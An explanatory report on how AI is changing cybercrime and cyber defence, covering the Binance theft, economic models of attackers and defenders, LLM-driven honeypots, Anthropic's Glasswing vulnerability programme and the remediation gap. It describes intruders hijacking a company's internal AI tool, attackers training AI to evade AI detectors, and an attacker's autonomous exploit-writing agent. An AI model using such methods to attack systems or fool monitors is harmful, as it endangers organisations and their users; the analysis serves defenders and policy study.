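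The attackers first used AI on October 20, when they used one of Binance's own internal AI tools to help them take over the computers of two more engineers. Ori Segal, the head of a security company, considered this the only new step in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he benefits from concern about fake interviews, but his account is consistent with Binance's.

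Others think AI probably helped the attackers prepare. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers told Bloomberg AI may also help them choose which companies to rob. These views and Segal's could both be right, because Segal was describing what the theft required, and investigators who examine a victim's computers may find no trace of how the thieves picked their targets or wrote their messages.

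Cheaper preparation would hardly have affected the decision to attack Binance. If the five months of work cost $5 million, the attack would have made sense even without AI, because a 1% chance of taking the $6.3 billion at stake would have been worth about $63 million. For a target this rich, AI matters more if it improves the chance of success or lets the same people prepare several thefts at once.

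The use of Binance's own tool weakened the defences instead of making the attack cheaper. Companies give AI tools access to many internal systems, and an intruder who takes over such a tool may get the same access. In the attack condition, this reduces p, the chance that the defender blocks the attempt.

Cashing out remained difficult. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes thousands of apparently automated transactions intended to disguise where the money came from. Such automation does not need AI, and it did not stop Binance and others from freezing or intercepting about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, by November 3. Later that month the FBI said the United States had seized more than $1.2 billion (SecurityWeek, *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance*, 2026), though the two sums may overlap. Even so, the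 thieves could have kept more than $3 billion, nearly as much as all cryptocurrency thieves stole in 2025.

### Why small organisations may be at greater risk

By making attacks cheaper, AI could make small companies worth attacking, even if the same savings would make no difference to an attack on Binance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) focuses on "trailing-edge organisations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

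Murphy and Stone think that this neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. There are many more vulnerable organisations than skilled attackers, and most attacks have needed a skilled person at several steps. People with those skills can often earn a good living in legitimate software jobs, and police sometimes identify attackers from habits that show in their work. A small company could be easy to break into and still go unharmed because no capable attacker had time to target it.

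AI could end this protection even if the company's defences get no worse. Suppose a successful attack on a small firm brings in $20,000, the firm blocks 90% of attempts, and nobody gets punished. An attacker can expect to take in $2,000 per attempt. If each attempt costs $2,500, the attacker loses money on average, but if AI cuts the cost to $250, the attacker makes an average profit of $1,750. If the firm relied on blocking alone, it would have to stop 98.75% of attempts to bring that profit down to zero.

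Murphy and Stone add that AI will help attackers develop exploits sooner, so these organisations will have to install updates faster than even well-run companies do today. They doubt many will do so in time, because companies tend to raise security spending only after a successful attack. Companies also do not bear all the harm from an attack, since a firm that loses its customers' data rarely has to compensate them fully.

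The argument is sound as economics, but it depends on AI reducing the whole cost of an attack. Criminals still have to extract payment from a small firm and launder the money, and a $20,000 ransom leaves little to spend on either. Many small firms also keep their email and files with large technology companies, which give them some built-in security. Murphy and Stone accept this but point out that these firms often run their own software too.

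The evidence on whether attackers are already turning to smaller victims is mixed. Amazon described a criminal who attacked weakly protected networks in large numbers and left the others alone, which largely fits the argument. The number of victims that ransomware gangs name has also risen sharply. But among the ransom payments Chainalysis traced, the median more than quadrupled in 2025. A move towards small firms should have lowered it, unless small firms are now less likely to pay.

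### How much of the FBI's loss figures is due to AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime, mostly from Americans. For 2025 it recorded just over a million complaints and losses of nearly $21 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. For the first time, it also counted complaints that involved AI. These numbered about 22,000 and accounted for roughly $893 million, or 4% of total losses.

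The true share could be higher, because a victim usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a message. But some of the $893 million would have been lost anyway, since a fraudster who uses AI might have succeeded without it. Investment fraud, the costliest category, was already a huge business when workers in scam compounds typed messages by hand.

The timing is also a reason for caution about attributing the growth in losses to AI. Reported losses roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out, and then doubled between 2022 and 2025. If AI had been the main cause, growth should have sped up after 2022, unless other causes weakened at the same time.

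Phishing, the crime for which AI's savings are best documented, does not show a clear increase either. Complaints rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, then fell to about 193,000 in 2024. These counts are a weak measure of how many phishing emails criminals send, because people seldom report an email that did not fool them and may report one that did under another heading, such as investment fraud.

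Even if AI had caused all the growth in losses since 2022, it would account for only about half of the 2025 total. Losses were already growing fast before then, so AI's share is probably much smaller, but a more precise estimate isn't possible from the FBI's data.

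## Arguments over who gains when both sides have AI

Software companies, banks and security firms use AI too, often the same models that criminals use. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that the effects of equal improvements on both sides often do not cancel out, and that equal growth in effort can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

### When both sides find more flaws

In one model, an attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds one that the defender has missed.

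Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability f, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can use a particular flaw if it finds the flaw (probability f) and the defender does not (probability 1 − f). On average it will hold 100 × f(1 − f) unfixed flaws, and the chance that it holds at least one is

1 − (1 − f(1 − f))¹⁰⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the defender misses | Unfixed flaws the attacker holds, on average | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
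|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides find few of the flaws in a piece of software, they rarely find the same ones. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 1% of them, each finds about one, and the defender's repair has only a 1% chance of removing a flaw the attacker has found. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that, for this reason, looking for flaws does little to disarm attackers. When both sides find nearly all the flaws, the defender has already fixed almost every flaw the attacker discovers.

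In a program with 100 flaws, the attacker has at least a 95% chance of holding a usable one whenever each side finds between about 3% and 97% of them. If better tools took both sides from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 90%, the defender would be just as exposed as before, with the attacker holding nine unfixed flaws on average. In a larger program with 10,000 flaws, the attacker would hold about 99 even if both sides found 99% of them.

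Attackers can succeed even if they find far fewer flaws than defenders do. If there are 100 flaws, and the defender finds 90% of them and the attacker only 10%, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. Lohn gives a similar example. A strong defensive system deals with a million likely flaws and techniques, while a weak attacking system comes up with only a thousand. The attacker gets in if any of the thousand is missing from the million.

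Both examples assume that the two sides search independently. Lohn points out that if the stronger system finds everything the weaker one finds, and more, the weaker attacker gets nothing. AI could increase this overlap, because systems built in similar ways may tend to notice the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought more overlap would favour defenders. In the extreme case, where both sides use the same model and get identical results, a defender who searches first leaves the attacker with nothing.

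### New flaws and slow repairs

The example also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but programmers add new ones when they write more code, and AI helps them write much more of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to gain a clear advantage only if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, proved a related result about defending AI systems. They assumed a fixed number of possible attacks, some minimum chance of finding each one in every round of testing, and repairs that work and last. Under these conditions the defender eventually blocks every attack. With 100 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, the defender has at least a 95% chance of finishing within 153 rounds. If new kinds of attack keep becoming possible, the defender still eventually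 blocks each one but may never have all of them blocked at the same time.

Instant repair is the least realistic assumption. Seventeen months after Hyundai and Kia offered their free software upgrade, owners of about 40% of eligible cars had not installed it. Suppose computer owners likewise install only 60% of the available repairs. If both sides find all 100 flaws, the attacker can still use about 40 of them against a typical machine. The number of usable flaws peaks at about 42, when each side finds 83% of them, and then falls only slightly, so the later advantage for defenders almost disappears.

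Many attacks do not need a new flaw. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. Most of them used basic methods such as reusing exposed login details, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

Phishing may also follow a different pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast software flaws with missile defence, where each interceptor has some chance of missing and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of missiles. If both sides double their missiles, twice as many attacking missiles get through, however many each side starts with. They left phishing for later work, but it seems closer to missile defence. A filter that blocks 97% of phishing emails lets through 30 out of 1,000 and 300 out of 10,000, and attackers can always send more.

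### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In the example with 100 flaws, the defender's tools work equally well whatever the attacker does. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, drops this assumption. In Bono's model, the attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for instance by learning to evade a detection system. The chance of a breach is

xh / (xh + (1 − x)(1 + e))

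Here x is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI. The attacker's AI multiplies the strength of attacks by h, and e measures how much the defender's AI helps.

Suppose x is 20%. A defender with good AI tools (e = 3) reduces the chance of a breach to 6%. If the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of attacks, the chance rises to 11%. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defender's tools, the chance rises to 17%. Bono calls this halving the adversarial discount. The tools are still worth having, since without them the chance would be 33%.

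The discount means that the more defensive AI a company installs, the more attackers gain from learning to get round it. But this need not lead to endless escalation. Bono proves that if attackers cannot wear down defences too quickly, and some other conditions hold, each side's investment settles at a level that does not depend on where the two sides started.

A company has many attack surfaces, meaning places where someone could try to get in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. If its security team has to divide its attention equally among them, each new surface weakens the defence of the others. The team can make up for this by using what it learns on one surface to protect the rest. For example, a suspicious login to a cloud account may explain a strange email received an hour earlier.

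Bono compares how much a little more AI helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender. Starting from the point where neither side has yet invested in AI, the number of surfaces multiplies this ratio by N/(1 + g(N − 1)), where N is the number of surfaces and g is how much of the information from one surface is useful on another. The formula gives these multipliers:

| Information useful on other surfaces | 10 surfaces | 100 surfaces |
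|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

With full sharing, attackers gain nothing from the number of surfaces. In a large organisation, making just 10% of the information useful on other surfaces cuts the attackers' multiplier from 100 to 9.2.

These figures depend on the assumption that attention is scarce. Automated systems may be able to watch an extra surface with almost no extra effort, and then sharing would matter less. Bono did not fit the model to data on real attacks. Sharing cannot stop a break-in that arrives through a trusted supplier's software and can only help the company notice what the intruders do next.

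Companies that share information could detect campaigns that no single victim would recognise. Bono expects them to share too little, because each company bears the burden of contributing while all of them benefit. Bono also says they may spend too much on protecting only themselves, since some of that protection sends attackers to other targets. Bono did not derive either claim from the model, but the second has some support from the Italian banks whose guards drove robbers to unguarded branches nearby.

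### When faster repair beats more searching

Majumdar and Chavan also studied how a defender should divide its money between finding flaws and repairing the damage quickly. They used a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing. The defender decides how much to spend, and then the attacker decides how hard to search. No harm is done if the defender finds the flaw first and closes it, but an attacker who gets there first profits from the flaw until the defender repairs it.

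The attacker gives up if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ income per day × search speed ÷ cost of search

The left side describes the defender and the right side describes the attacker. If AI halves the attacker's cost of searching, the defender has to double the left side, for example by repairing twice as fast. In the attack condition, faster discovery blocks more attempts and faster repair reduces the attacker's take. The model does not include punishment.

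Majumdar and Chavan then calculated the best spending plan at different attack costs. They compared a defender who can pay for both discovery and repair with one who can pay only for discovery. The units are arbitrary, and a repair takes one unit of time on average if the defender spends nothing extra.

| Cost of attack effort | Best use of extra money | Expected time under attack, discovery only | Expected time under attack, both options |
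|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | Faster repair only | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | Both | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | Both, enough to deter attack | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | None needed | 0 | 0 |

In the cheapest case, the attacker searches so hard that it wins the race about 73% of the time, even against the defender's best plan. A little more discovery by the defender would rarely change the winner, whereas faster repair shortens every successful attack. Faster repair was therefore the better choice, even though Majumdar and Chavan set the cost of each unit of repair speed at twice that of a unit of discovery.

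The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the attacker earning money gradually. That assumption fits spying or renting out infected computers, but not the Binance theft, which was over in minutes. Repairing a flaw the next day does little about a theft like that, so a fast response has to interrupt the intruder or freeze the money.

### Making attackers waste their effort

Defenders can also make attacks take more work by setting up honeypots, decoy computers that look real but contain nothing of value. If half of the machines that look vulnerable are decoys, an attacker has to break into an average of two machines for each real victim.

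*Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging decoys by how much effort they demand from the attacker for each unit of the defender's resources. Returning intruders can often recognise older decoys because these reset after each visit, deleting any files the intruder left. The proposed decoy saves each intruder's changes and shows them to him when he returns. A language model writes replies to unusual commands, but ordinary software keeps the record of files, because language models tend to lose track of them.

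They expect this to work best against opportunistic criminals who attack many machines at once. These attackers stand to gain little from each machine, so a modest extra cost, or doubt about whether the stolen data is real, may be enough to deter them. A government spying on a particular target will not give up so easily, though a decoy may still delay it and reveal its methods.

So far the evidence covers only the defender's side. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues cut the text that the AI model had to process by about 63% per session, but have not yet measured how much effort real attackers waste. They also found that some models printed their reasoning on the screen, such as "The user wants to", which no real computer would do. One model gave plausible replies 97% of the time in a laboratory test but only 57% in the working decoy, until the researchers filtered out the reasoning.

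AI may also make decoys less effective. An hour wasted on a decoy is a significant loss for a skilled criminal, but an hour of an AI agent's time may cost very little. Whether decoys are still worthwhile will depend on which side's computing costs more.

### Is attack easier to automate than defence?

According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert review for American decision makers, AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term. The review argues that AI can help attackers find flaws, write exploits and deceive people in fewer, faster steps. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems that people are using.

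Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026, as Martin reports, that attackers can easily tell whether something worked, because the exploit runs or the malware contacts its owner. Automated tools do well with clear signals like this. Defenders often lack one, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder.

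Defenders also work on live systems. An attacker may lose nothing when an attack fails, but a bad repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted many other businesses. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each risky action and take responsibility for it, and he cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

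This argument is strong for monitoring networks and responding to intruders, but weaker for finding and fixing flaws in code. A defender fixing a flaw has almost as clear a signal as an attacker, because it can run the exploit before the repair and check whether the exploit still works afterwards. It is harder to know whether the repair will break something else, though better automated testing could help.

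Criminals also lack some useful signals. An intruder cannot be sure that nobody has noticed him, and a ransomware gang does not know whether a victim will pay. Some mistakes are expensive for criminals too. If a gang's AI destroys the files it was supposed to lock, the gang can no longer sell the victim a way to recover them.

Evidence from 2026 does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Martin wrote that software makers had released patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Counts of ransomware victims did rise sharply, but they do not measure how much AI contributed.

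Chismon still advises organisations to use AI, beginning with low-risk tasks such as summarising reports about new threats, and to keep improving their security by ordinary means in the meantime. The NCSC is itself building Cyber Shield, a system meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks.

### Who can afford the best AI?

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them watch more systems and respond in real time, but that this may change for three reasons.

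The cost of running AI may favour attackers. Older security software needed little computing power, but the most capable AI systems can be expensive to run, especially if they work on a problem for a long time. A defender may not be able to afford to run them on all of its systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one promising part of those systems.

This is a serious problem for software and settings that only one organisation has, but much less so for software that many people share. If a thorough AI search of a popular program costs $1 million and the program has 100 million users, the search costs one cent per user. Attackers can also spread their costs over many victims, as Schechter and Smith showed, but they have to pay for the search themselves, while the program's maker can charge its customers.

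Lohn adds that defenders have an advantage inside their own networks, where they can run a large model on their own machines and give it access to everything. An intruder has to use a small model, borrow the victim's computers or send data out to a model elsewhere, and each of these limits what he can do or risks giving him away. The advantage does not apply to searching publicly available code, which an attacker can do on his own machines.

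CNAS's second reason is that AI may soon carry out whole attacks without human help. Its main concern is war, where planning a cyberattack can take months and the army may not want to wait. Speed matters less to most criminals, who can usually choose when to attack. But automating every step of an attack would also remove the bottlenecks that have kept some crimes small, although criminals would still have to launder the money.

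The third reason is that AI systems are unreliable. Like Chismon, CNAS thinks this favours attackers, particularly those who do not care about accidental damage.

Chad Heitzenrater of the research organisation RAND is more optimistic. In a 2025 paper on the economics of cybersecurity, he argued that AI may reduce attackers' advantage under the right conditions. Bono presents the adversarial discount model as a formal version of this idea, in which defenders do better if attackers have trouble adapting and information spreads well. Put this way, Heitzenrater's view is compatible with Chismon's, because Chismon describes what most organisations can do with AI now, while the optimistic case depends on conditions few of them have yet met.

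### Layers of defence and the value of detection

Most large organisations use several layers of defence, so an intruder who gets past one still faces the others. Lohn, who works at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in an article that this approach breaks down against attackers who adapt and operate on a large scale. CSET summarises the article in *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

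Layered defences are much weaker against an attacker who can adapt. Suppose there are five layers and each stops 90% of attempts. An attacker who has to start again after every failure succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, while one who can retry the layer that stopped him needs only about 50 tries. Hobbs opened the Chubb lock in much the same way, by setting one lever at a time.

Chubb's detector lock was designed to stop this by jamming when a picker made a mistake, and detection does the same in a network. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each failed try and throwing the intruder out, the intruder gets through all five layers about 16% of the time. If that chance rises to 20%, the success rate falls to 0.6%. An AI attacker that makes many more attempts also gives defenders more chances to notice it.

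The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* suggests that defenders will have an advantage in the long run. Security companies can train AI models to recognise attacks using the enormous amounts of data they collect from their customers' computers, and criminals have no comparable data. In the short run, however, the paper predicts that attackers will benefit because many organisations adopt new defences slowly and concentrate on complying with rules.

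The advantage in data is real, but it may not last for a particular security product. A criminal who obtains the product can practise against it until an attack goes unnoticed, the kind of adaptation in Bono's model. Lohn also warns that attackers can deceive AI systems into missing things, and that there have historically been more ways to deceive more capable systems.

### Eighteen arguments and no single answer

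Over the whole contest, attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. The National Academies and CNAS both begin from this common idea, but it is misleading about any one attack, in which the intruder may have to get past every layer of defence and a single mistake can expose him.

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considered how AI might change each one. These are some of the most relevant to crime:

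| Argument | Side it favours | How AI might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders design their own networks | Defenders | Could give small organisations expert help with their settings |
| Defenders outnumber attackers and share information | Defenders | Could help them share faster, but also create more attackers |
| Attacks take time | Defenders | Weaker if AI speeds up every slow step |
| Attackers need only one success | Attackers | Stronger if attempts multiply faster than blocking improves |
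| Defenders cannot interrupt normal business | Attackers | Weaker if AI can test repairs reliably |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Attackers | Stronger, because approvals do not get faster when technology does |
| Many systems share the same flaw | Attackers | Stronger if AI repeats the same mistakes, weaker if it varies its designs |

Lohn did not try to add these up, and counting them would be pointless because they differ so much in importance. Some hardly apply to criminals. For example, the risk that an attack will start a war restrains governments but means little to a ransomware gang.

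A shorter CSET brief on the same research concludes that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if they keep up with new discoveries and use their power to slow certain operations. A company can delay large file transfers, slow mass encryption, or require a person to approve the deletion of important data. Such measures delay an honest employee by a few minutes but can take away most of the benefit of attacking at machine speed. CSET stresses that this advantage is far from guaranteed.

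### How long would an early advantage for attackers last?

Garfinkel and Dafoe, the National Academies and the Irregular Warfare Initiative all say that attackers gain first and defenders may gain later. They give different reasons for this change, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect it when defenders have found nearly all the flaws. The National Academies think it depends on defenders using AI to continuously check systems, repair them and look for intruders. The Irregular Warfare Initiative thinks it depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI. These developments could happen years apart, and none of the three sources gives a date.

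A shift in the balance would also be hard to detect. The National Academies note that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend. Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so a record number of repairs could mean that defenders have found nearly all of them or that many remain.

*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) warns that forecasts of this kind have often failed. Before the First World War, armies already had machine guns and barbed wire, but most analysts did not realise how much these favoured defence until trench warfare began.

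## Finding and fixing software flaws in 2026

The argument that defenders will eventually have the advantage assumes that they repair every flaw they find. Since April 2026, AI models have found serious flaws in real software much faster than people can check and repair them, so 2026 is a first real test of that assumption.

### From discovery to installation

wolfSSL is a free code library that protects connections on billions of devices. It had a flaw that let an attacker forge security certificates, so a criminal could have put up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. An AI model called Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit for it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the company that makes the model.

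After the discovery, somebody had to check that the flaw was real and report it privately to wolfSSL's maintainers, the programmers who look after the code. The maintainers had to write and release a repair, known as a patch. The flaw also received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Even after the release, a device stays vulnerable until its maker or owner installs the patch.

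| Step | Who does it | What AI had changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Software makers, researchers, criminals | Much faster |
| Checking | Security firms and maintainers | Human reviewers still set the pace |
| Writing a patch | Maintainers | AI can draft patches, but people still review them |
| Publication | Finders and maintainers | Attackers can turn a patch into an exploit sooner |
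| Installation | Owners of the machines | Little sign of change |

People who find a flaw usually keep it secret while the maintainers work on a fix. By convention they publish the details after 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic follows this convention but plans to cut the period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

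A patch also helps attackers, because anyone who compares the code before and after it can see the flaw it fixed. System owners who delay installing the patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

The remediation gap is the difference between the number of flaws found and the number fixed on the machines people use. Nobody can measure all of it, because published figures usually track a flaw only until a patch is released.

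### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. The company limited access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let them fix important software before criminals had a model this capable.

Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

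Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company admitted about 150 more organisations to the programme in June, including power, water and health care providers. By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it, and companies everywhere build their products on it. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) published the November ones:

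| Open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Companies could fix their own code faster because they did not have to wait for a volunteer. In three weeks, business customers used a Claude tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, which it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity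 capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Checking is an even tighter bottleneck than patching. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce Claude's findings. They had reviewed 5,008 by August 26, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and 6,376 by November 2. The firms reviewed about 20 findings a day over that period, while Claude added more than 170 a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Claude found nothing else.

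Anthropic has responded by sending more findings straight to maintainers. By November it had reported 5,087, including 3,225 without an independent check. This gets reports out sooner but leaves unpaid programmers to work out which ones are real.

### A criminal group's AI-built zero-day

In May Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), it bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code sent to a phone) that many services require after a password.

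The group planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, which would have spread the development cost across them. But mistakes in its code probably interfered with its use, and the maker of the targeted software issued a patch after Google reported the flaw. IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) points out that the attackers also needed valid login details for each victim. They would therefore still have had to steal or buy passwords.

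The case matters because finding a new flaw used to require rare skills. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account of AI finding one for anyone on the open criminal forums. A single exploit hardly changes the totals, though. Attackers used 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

### The rise in disclosures

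By June the flaws that AI had helped to find were appearing in public records. The research organisation Epoch AI counted only serious CVEs from 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, to exclude unreliable reports from lesser-known sources. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* puts the June count at about 1,500. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement.

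The increase began before Mythos, so Mythos cannot explain all of it. Poleg, who tracks a slightly different group of 20 companies, found that disclosures were already rising steeply in February. Those companies disclosed 2,363 serious flaws in July, up from 433 a year earlier. Epoch AI suggests that some of the increase may come from more people looking for bugs, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions changes in how organisations report them.

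More disclosures do not mean that software became less secure, because most of the flaws were already in the code, and a software maker that reports its own flaws has usually fixed them. VulnCheck, a security company, found that CVEs for Google's Chrome browser had increased by 563% in a year. This is probably because Google got better at finding flaws.

Attackers' use of the flaws is a better measure of danger. Google's security researchers examined it in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that disclosures of all kinds rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Exploitation rose too, but by less:

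| Flaws that attackers exploited, monthly average | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws that were already public (the remainder) | 2.5 | 7 |

More than half of the increase came from flaws that were already public. Google suggests that criminals may be using AI to study patches and announcements, which is easier than finding new flaws. The figures cannot prove that AI caused this pattern.

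Much of the increase in zero-days came in August, when attackers used 22. From January to July they used an average of nine or ten a month, slightly above the 2025 level. August could be the start of a large increase or just an unusual month.

Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been exploited. This fits Allodi and colleagues' description of a work-averse attacker who reuses a few convenient flaws and ignores the rest. But attackers exploited more of the dangerous flaws than in 2025. In eight months, Google counted 75 exploited flaws that it rated high-risk, compared with 28 in all of 2025.

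Flaws found by AI are more likely than others to be useful to attackers. Half of the flaws that Google identified as found by AI would let an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI tools at critical software. Its count is incomplete because CVE records have no standard label for flaws found by AI.

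### From disclosure to attack in four days

One of these flaws was in BeyondTrust, software that lets technicians control computers remotely. An AI research tool called Hacktron found it. After the details became public in February, Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more groups within seven. The attackers stole data and installed programs that used the victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency.

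By autumn some attackers had automated this step. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. It held a system named exploit_agent, which compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation without a person involved. The server also held data stolen from victims, so at least part of the operation had worked.

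The automation has clear limits. Google also reported many AI-written exploits that do not work, and said the attack tools now in use "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that help defenders catch them. But an attacker who can test exploits automatically loses little if most of them fail.

Many owners take much longer than four days to install a patch. A business that installed the BeyondTrust patch after two weeks would have been exposed to the first attackers for ten days, and most British businesses have not set themselves a two-week deadline for installing patches.

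### How many flaws did Glasswing fix?

Anthropic's public records supply most of the numbers on the remediation gap, but VulnCheck and Anthropic interpret them very differently. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results of Anthropic's programme "a staggering failure", while Anthropic says the programme finds real flaws faster than people can deal with them.

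| | VulnCheck's count | Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 37,966 findings | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers |
| Fixed by November 2 | 217 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 0.6% | 12% |
| New fixes since the previous count, about two months earlier | 15 | 208 |

The 37,966 findings are a poor basis for judging repairs, because most are possible flaws that nobody outside Anthropic has checked, and maintainers can't fix flaws they have not been told about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two accounts, concluded that some of VulnCheck's criticism holds up but some relies on misreading the figures. Twelve per cent is the fairer repair rate, though still low.

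The figure of 629 fixes is a total on Anthropic's dashboard, and the 217 is the number marked fixed in its ledger, which lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic keeps the details of a flaw hidden until the disclosure period ends, so the ledger probably lags behind the dashboard. Outsiders cannot yet verify most of the 629 fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found the same kind of mismatch in September, 421 against 202, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly.

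Both counts cover only open-source software, so they omit whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 repairs were probably missing from the ledger too. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and companies that run software on their own servers often repair it without requesting a CVE. These omitted fixes could easily outnumber the ones in the ledger many times over, but the evidence for them comes mainly from the companies themselves.

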